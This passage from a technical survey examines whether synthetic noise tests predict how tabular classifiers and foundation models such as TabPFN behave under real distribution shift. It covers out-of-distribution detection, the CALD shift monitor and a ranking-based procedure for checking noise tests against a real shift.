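Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on foundation models. They tested TabPFN v2 on 14 tables. The OOD rows belonged to classes missing from the context, while the clean rows belonged to known classes but came from new people, places or periods. A score based on confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.74 for the distance to the nearest context rows. Their own method, which combines confidence with three distances, reached 0.82, but it still flagged about half of the clean rows when set to catch 95% of the OOD rows.

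TabPFN's confidence didn't always return to the prior either. On some tables it fell with distance from the context, more steeply than for tree models, but on three others it rose. Confidence is therefore not a reliable way to detect out-of-distribution rows with these models. However, the experiment used unknown classes rather than noise, so it doesn't measure how often noised rows would go undetected.

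These results also affect which clean rows to use in a noise test. In a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 98% for known classes from familiar sources, 51% for known classes from new sources and 76% for the unknown class. Across six tasks, using clean rows from familiar sources raised the AUROC of eight detectors by 5 to 16 points. If a hospital's deployed system will serve new patients, the clean rows should come from patients who are not in the context, because further visits by patients who are in it will look unrealistically familiar.

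Results may also change between versions of the same model. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's uncertainty depends on the synthetic tables used to train it, and that later versions added missing values, uninformative columns and outliers to those tables. These additions might make the later versions less confident on noised rows, but a tester would have to measure this for each version.

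### Unfamiliar combinations of categories

Categorical noise can't push a row towards infinity, so the arguments about extreme values don't apply, as Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge. Instead, it produces rows whose individual values all appear in the training data but whose combination of values does not. Suppose a bank records whether applicants own a car and whether they pay for car insurance. In the training data, half answer yes to both questions and half answer no to both. Of those who answer yes, 90% repay, compared with 10% of those who answer no. The tester flips each answer with probability 0.1.

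Each column still contains 50% yes and 50% no, so a detector that checks one column at a time has an AUROC of 0.5. But in 18% of the rows the two answers now contradict each other, which never happened in training. Another 1% have both answers flipped, so the answers still agree and the rows look normal. A detector that checks both columns together can score every contradictory row above the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.59, the highest possible on these two columns.

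Whether the classifier's own uncertainty detects contradictory rows depends on how training weights the two columns. Car ownership and insurance always agreed in the training data, so the data can't determine how much weight each should get. A logistic regression that splits the weight equally gives contradictory rows a 50% chance of repayment, so its confidence detects them as well as the pair check does. A decision tree needs only one of the columns and doesn't use the other, so its confidence stays at 90% on every row and its AUROC is 0.5. In an ensemble where half the members use car ownership and the other half use insurance, the members disagree on exactly the contradictory rows. Ensemble disagreement can therefore detect these rows well even if it fails on a column scaled by 1,000.

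This may explain a conflict in the literature. Meijerink and colleagues got poor results from ensembles, which they considered at odds with Ovadia and colleagues' earlier finding that ensembles were robust to shift. But the earlier tabular test randomised categorical values, which kept every row within the range of ordinary inputs, while Meijerink and colleagues multiplied columns by up to 1,000. A tester should therefore report OOD results for numerical and categorical noise separately before combining them.

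Distance scores can miss impossible combinations of categorical values. With unscaled one-hot encoding, every changed value moves a row by the same amount, so the distance to the nearest training row depends only on how many columns differ. In a wide table, many clean rows also differ from every training row in one or two columns, so a row with one impossible pair of values doesn't stand out. An autoencoder or density model that has learned which values occur together is a better baseline. The tester can check it on rows that break a known rule, such as male patients with a pregnancy code, before relying on it for combinations that are merely rare.

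## How well noise stands in for real distribution shift

Developers often run a noise test because they have no labelled data from the hospital, region or year in which the classifier will be used. The results carry over only if the new data differ from the old in roughly the way noised rows differ from clean ones, which is not the case for many real shifts.

### What noise changes and what real shifts change

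Independent noise increases the spread of values in numerical columns and weakens the dependence between columns, but it does not change class frequencies. The table compares this noise with the three kinds of shift, using a bank's loan applicants as the example.

| Change | Single columns | Dependence between columns | Class frequencies | Correct probabilities for a recorded row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
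| Independent Gaussian noise | Wider | Weaker | Same | Move towards the class frequencies, on average |
| Categorical values redrawn from their frequencies | Same | Weaker | Same | Move towards the class frequencies, on average |
| Covariate shift: the bank starts lending to students | Can change in any way | Can change in any way | Usually change | Same |
| Label shift: a recession doubles defaults | Change with the mix of classes | Changes with the mix of classes | Change | All move in the same direction |
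| Concept shift: a loan defaults after 60 days, not 90 | Same | Same | Usually change | Change by different amounts for different rows |

Suppose a recession raises defaults from 30% to 60% of loans, while the applicants within each class look the same as before. The odds of repayment then fall by a factor of 3.5 for every applicant, so the right correction subtracts 1.25 from each applicant's log-odds. A correct repayment probability of 86% becomes 64%, and one of 40% becomes 16%. Noise would instead pull both towards the original repayment rate of 70%, so the first would tend to fall and the second to rise. A temperature fitted on noised rows can't correct for the recession, because it pulls both probabilities towards 50%.

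Noise can't produce data from a new population. Redrawing the employment value can change it to "student", but the rest of the row and its label still come from a salaried applicant. Noise also can't reproduce the effects of a new lending policy or a new cause of default.

Synthetic noise closely resembles a few real situations, most obviously random sensor errors and occasional data-entry mistakes. It matches noise added for privacy even better. Some surveys, for example, have a fixed probability of replacing each true answer with a random one, which is exactly a uniform redraw. If a classifier trained on true answers later receives privacy-protected ones, and the tester uses the survey's replacement probability, the noise test reproduces the deployment conditions.

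Even for sensors, random noise can fail to match real shift, because a badly adjusted instrument may add the same error to every reading. In the earlier one-column example, with classes centred on −1 and +1, adding 1 to every value lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 73.9%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to a similar 76.0%, but affects both classes equally. The constant error raises accuracy on the positive class to 97.7% and lowers it on the negative class to 50%. When instruments can drift, the tester should run a separate test with a constant error.

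### What happens under real shifts

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the TableShift benchmark. *AdapTable* reports that the study related performance to changes in inputs, in class frequencies and in the relation between inputs and labels, and found that performance loss correlated strongly with changes in class frequencies (label shift). Noise leaves class frequencies unchanged, so it omits the change most closely linked to performance loss in that benchmark.

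*AdapTable*'s results support the same conclusion. Its method estimates the new class frequencies from unlabelled rows and adjusts the predicted probabilities to match. On the credit dataset HELOC, this raised a neural network's macro F1 from 38.2% to 64.5%. Replacing the method's calibrator with Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, still gave 61.6%, so most of the gain seems to come from adjusting for class frequencies. On the Voting dataset, the full method gained only 1.3 points.

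Also in 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the WhyShift benchmark in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* and found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common kind of shift in the tables they studied. This need not conflict with the TableShift result, because class frequencies and the relation can change together, as when more applicants default while their recorded incomes and debts stay about the same. Noise also changes the relation, but mainly by weakening it, whereas a real change can strengthen or reverse it.

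*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* measured how well nine models ranked positive cases above negative ones, first on in-distribution rows and then on shifted ones. The ranking score fell fairly little under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift.

| Dataset | How the shifted rows differ | Familiar test rows | Shifted test rows | Loss |
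|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood Lead | Household poverty level | 1,476 | 11,466 | Largest |
| HELOC | Class frequencies | 278 | 6,914 | Intermediate |
| Voting | Southern US states instead of other regions | 4,694 | 23,103 | Smallest |

These small losses are weak evidence that the models' probabilities stay reliable. The ranking score compares positive cases with negative ones, so it doesn't depend on how common each class is. A pure label shift would leave it unchanged even if it made every probability wrong. The HELOC loss must therefore come from a change within the classes, or from chance. With 278 familiar rows and equally common classes, a ranking score near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03, half the largest loss in the study.

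The paper's summary also overstates its results. According to the summary, every model got worse under shift, but some of the reported losses are negative, which means performance improved. The summary also describes label shift as the most relevant type for these models, although the largest losses came from the change in poverty level. Two of the nine models have no results on Voting because of the computation they required.

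Models that scored higher on familiar rows also tended to score higher on shifted ones, as TableShift had found for older models. A noise test therefore helps in choosing between models only if it predicts something that the clean scores don't.

In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as differences between separately collected sets of photographs. Classifiers for tabular data may behave differently, but this result is a good reason to demand evidence before using a noise test to predict performance under real shift.

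The most direct test on tabular data would rank the same frozen classifiers under noise and under real shift. *AdapTable* comes close by comparing seven ways of adapting a network under both. Its own method came first under both, and the others helped little or did harm. However, the corrupted test sets had already shifted before they were corrupted, so the method may have won on them only because it was correcting the original shift. In the hospital tests by Ulmer and colleagues, the density models that detected a rescaled column failed to detect most groups of real patients. That result concerns detection rather than calibration, so it doesn't show how classifiers would rank.

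### Why a larger shift is not always a more harmful one

A tester can't predict accuracy on a new population by measuring its distance from the training data, finding the noise level that moves rows equally far, and reading the accuracy off the noise curve. A classifier's accuracy can differ greatly between datasets that are equally far from the training data.

*When to Trust a PFN* expresses the loss of accuracy as

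loss of accuracy = E[(r − 1) · error].

The average is over the old population. For each combination of inputs and label, r is its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one, and error is 1 if the classifier gets that case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Only changes in how often the classifier's mistakes occur affect the result. The formula assumes that every case in the new population could also have occurred in the old one.

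Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on a bank's salaried applicants and 70% accurate on its self-employed applicants, and each group makes up half of the total. Overall accuracy is 82.5%. It rises to 90% if the salaried share rises to 80%, and falls to 75% if that share falls to 20%. Both changes move 30% of applicants from one group to the other, so a measure of distance that ignores the classifier's mistakes can give both the same value.

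The one-column example shows the same problem with noise. Noise at s = 1 raises the column's variance from 2 to 3 and lowers accuracy to 76.0%. If the class means moved apart to −1.41 and +1.41 instead, the variance would also be 3, but accuracy would rise to 92.1%.

CALD, the monitor presented in *When to Trust a PFN*, is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift harms accuracy. It briefly retrains the final layers of a tabular foundation model to predict a set of familiar labelled rows correctly while reversing the model's earlier predictions on a new unlabelled batch. These two goals conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar, so the model does better on the labelled rows than it would with a familiar batch. An unusually low loss on those rows therefore triggers the alarm.

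In controlled tests, this signal tracked harm more closely than it did the size of the shift. It grew stronger as accuracy fell and stayed near chance when the inputs moved 0.7 standard deviations in a harmless direction, but harmless moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations also triggered it. The table shows how often CALD and a simple distance to the nearest rows raised an alarm on the paper's seven ordinary tabular datasets, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on familiar data. The paper defines a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points.

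| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Alarm, distance | Alarm, CALD with TabPFN | Alarm, CALD with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 points | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables | −3.1 | 77% | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| UCI Heart | −15.6 | 99% | 71% | 71% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

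The distance score flagged shifts almost regardless of whether they hurt the classifier's performance. On Adult Income, the shifted rows describe women, who less often have high incomes in this dataset. Predicting a low income is therefore correct more often, so accuracy rises even though the inputs are clearly different.

CALD raised no alarms there, but it raised more on Diabetes Readmission, where accuracy improved, than on UCI Heart, where accuracy fell 15.6 points. Across all 14 datasets, half built from images or text, it still balanced missed and false alarms better than 15 other detectors. That comparison favours CALD somewhat, because the researchers chose its learning rate using known shifted data. With a fixed learning rate and TabPFN, it detected only 29% of the UCI Heart batches.

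A monitor that receives only inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels unless the inputs change too. In the paper's appendix on shift types, the researchers swapped the class labels on ten datasets, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points without changing the inputs. CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value on nine of them. On the tenth, Covertype, it rose to 0.79 because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs. When the researchers changed the class frequencies instead, CALD's AUROC reached at least 0.92 on seven datasets, although accuracy barely changed.

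The noise level measures how strongly the tester disturbed the inputs, and the accuracy curve shows how much that noise hurt the classifier. Neither can predict how badly the classifier would do on a new population, even one equally far from the training data.

### The case for noise tests

Noise tests take little effort to run, and the tester knows how strong the noise is and keeps all the labels. Results on real shifted data, such as next year's borrowers, arrive late and reflect several changes at once. Defenders of noise tests can also argue that a failure under noise may reveal a real weakness, even though a pass proves little about other shifts.

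The argument from cost is sound. The argument from failure holds only if the noise is of a kind and strength that could occur in use, and if the classifier does worse than a reasonable alternative on the same noisy copies. The comparison is needed because even a classifier that is perfect on clean data can become overconfident under noise. A classifier that fails under noise can still suit its new setting well. If it depends on one precise laboratory test, noise in that column will hurt it badly, but moving it to a new hospital with equally good equipment may not. If the new equipment is better, the classifier may even be underconfident, as in the simulations by Luijken and colleagues.

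If the noise level comes from a measured error, as in the blood pressure example, good calibration under that noise is also direct evidence, but only about readings with that error.

Noise is also a good way to test an alarm that relies on confidence. *When to Trust a PFN* proposes a second signal for CALD that compares confidence on the new batch with the model's usual probability for the true class. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if confidence has also dropped. With TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, the share of harmless shifts that correctly raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But the paper warns that an overconfident model would suppress true alarms. The one-column classifier would do this, because its mean confidence rises under noise. A noise test takes little effort and would reveal the problem before anyone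 relied on the alarm.

Random noise does not test a classifier against worst-case inputs, however. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 100 columns. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically move the total by about 1, because they mostly cancel out. An attacker who moves every column by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the total by 10. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked models by deliberately altering rows while keeping them valid. On a credit dataset, TabPFNv2 then classified only 8.5% of the positive cases correctly, and TabICL 10.2%.

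### Closer substitutes and their costs

**Changing the class frequencies** is almost as easy as adding noise. The tester resamples the labelled test set so that one class becomes more common, as in CALD. This reproduces a pure label shift with real rows and real labels. In the one-column example, the tester might reduce the positive class from 50% to 20% of the rows. The figures below are again calculated from the two bell curves.

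| After resampling | Share of rows | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 30% | 57% | 80% |
| Predicted negative | 70% | 95% | 86% |
| All rows | 100% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Overall accuracy and mean confidence are unchanged, and ECE stays at zero because the errors in the two classes cancel at every confidence level. But the positive predictions are now 23 points overconfident, which the tester can find only by scoring the predicted classes separately. Resampling can't show what happens if the applicants within each class also change.

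**Holding out a group** means training without one region, age group or type of customer and then testing on it. The test data have real combinations of values and real labels, but the tester has to train a new classifier on less data, so the test evaluates the training method rather than the classifier already in use. The difference between the held-out group and the training data must also resemble the expected change. For example, a test that holds out the southern states is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform on next year's voters in the north.

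Testing on a later period comes closest to ordinary deployment, because the classifier learns from past data and predicts later cases. The main drawback is the wait for new data. A tester can avoid it by using old data, such as training on loans up to 2021 and testing on those from 2023, but this gives only one shift, and its effects may depend on what happened in that year.

**Testing at another site** captures differences in population, equipment and record-keeping together. It requires access to the other site's data and work to match the columns. If "smoker" means current smokers in one hospital and anyone who has ever smoked in another, treating the two columns as the same creates errors that a careful deployment would not have. Even with thousands of patients, a test at one new hospital samples only one hospital, so the interval around the score doesn't cover differences between hospitals.

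**Perturbations designed for one field** need no new data, but they require expert knowledge. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, designed three for tables of gut bacteria. Each row gives the shares of several hundred kinds of bacteria, which add up to 1, and most are zero. Gaussian noise would produce negative shares and fill nearly all the zeros. The researchers instead removed common bacteria, turned small values into zeros, or filled zeros with values that occurred elsewhere in the same column. They then rescaled each row to add up to 1. They altered only the rows to be predicted.

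The researchers tested four tabular foundation models, a random forest and XGBoost on six datasets, using the ranking score. Filling zeros lowered performance the most. The foundation model TabDPT lost up to 32 points on a 100-point scale, while the two tree-based models were much more stable. When the researchers added zeros, TabDPT was the only model to improve significantly, by up to 19.7 points. Removing common bacteria improved the random forest by an average of 7.4 points on one diabetes dataset. The choice of model can therefore depend on which perturbation the tester considers realistic, even when all the perturbations come from the same field.

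Perciballi and colleagues conclude that protecting the informative columns is not enough to keep predictions stable, but their method of choosing those columns weakens this conclusion. They removed the highest-ranked columns one by one until a random forest's ranking score fell by 3 points, then protected the removed columns. Just before the last removal, the remaining columns still gave nearly the full score, so the columns they altered could contain much of the predictive information. Some of the losses may therefore come from destroyed information rather than from sensitivity to irrelevant changes. The values that replaced zeros may also be unrealistically large, since bacteria that a laboratory misses are usually rare, as they acknowledge.

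The data include two cohorts for cirrhosis and two for type 2 diabetes. To check the perturbations against real distribution shift, a tester could train on one cohort and test on the other for the same disease, using the columns they share, and compare the losses with those under each perturbation.

### Checking noise against one real shift

The same kind of check works for any noise test, provided that the tester can get labels for at least one real shift.

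1. Choose a shift that resembles the expected one, such as another hospital, and at least ten classifiers.
2. Train all of them on the original population and freeze them.
3. Score each one on clean rows, on noised copies and on the shifted rows.
4. Calculate how much each score worsened under noise and under the real shift.
5. Compare the two orders with Kendall's tau.

Comparing the changes in step 4 is essential because rankings of the raw scores can agree for an uninteresting reason. The table gives invented results for five classifiers.

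| Classifier | ECE, clean | ECE, noised | ECE, new hospital | Increase under noise | Increase at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The noised scores rank the classifiers in the same order as the scores from the new hospital (tau = 1), but so do the clean scores. The increases over the clean scores under noise and at the new hospital agree on the order of only five of the ten pairs of classifiers (tau = 0), so noise gave no information about which classifiers would degrade most at the new hospital.

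The tester also needs separate clean rows to measure each increase in ECE. If both increases are calculated from the same clean ECE, a chance error in that ECE raises or lowers both together and makes them appear to agree. The tester can avoid this by splitting the clean rows in half and using one half for the comparison with noise and the other for the comparison with the real shift.

Five classifiers are too few for a firm conclusion, because two rankings of five agree on at least eight of the ten pairs by chance about 12% of the time. With ten classifiers, agreement on at least 33 of the 45 pairs happens by chance about 4% of the time. Both figures assume the classifiers are unrelated, so ten versions of the same network provide less evidence than ten different methods.

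The tester should also choose the score in advance, because rankings under a real shift can depend on it. Among six unadapted classifiers in *AdapTable*'s results for Voting, the neural network ranked last on balanced accuracy and first on macro F1, while the random forest ranked the opposite way. With results like these, a tester who tried both scores could report either agreement or disagreement with the noise test.

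If the increases agree, the tester has some reason to use noise when comparing other classifiers for similar hospitals. The result doesn't extend to other kinds of shift, such as a new treatment that changes which patients survive.
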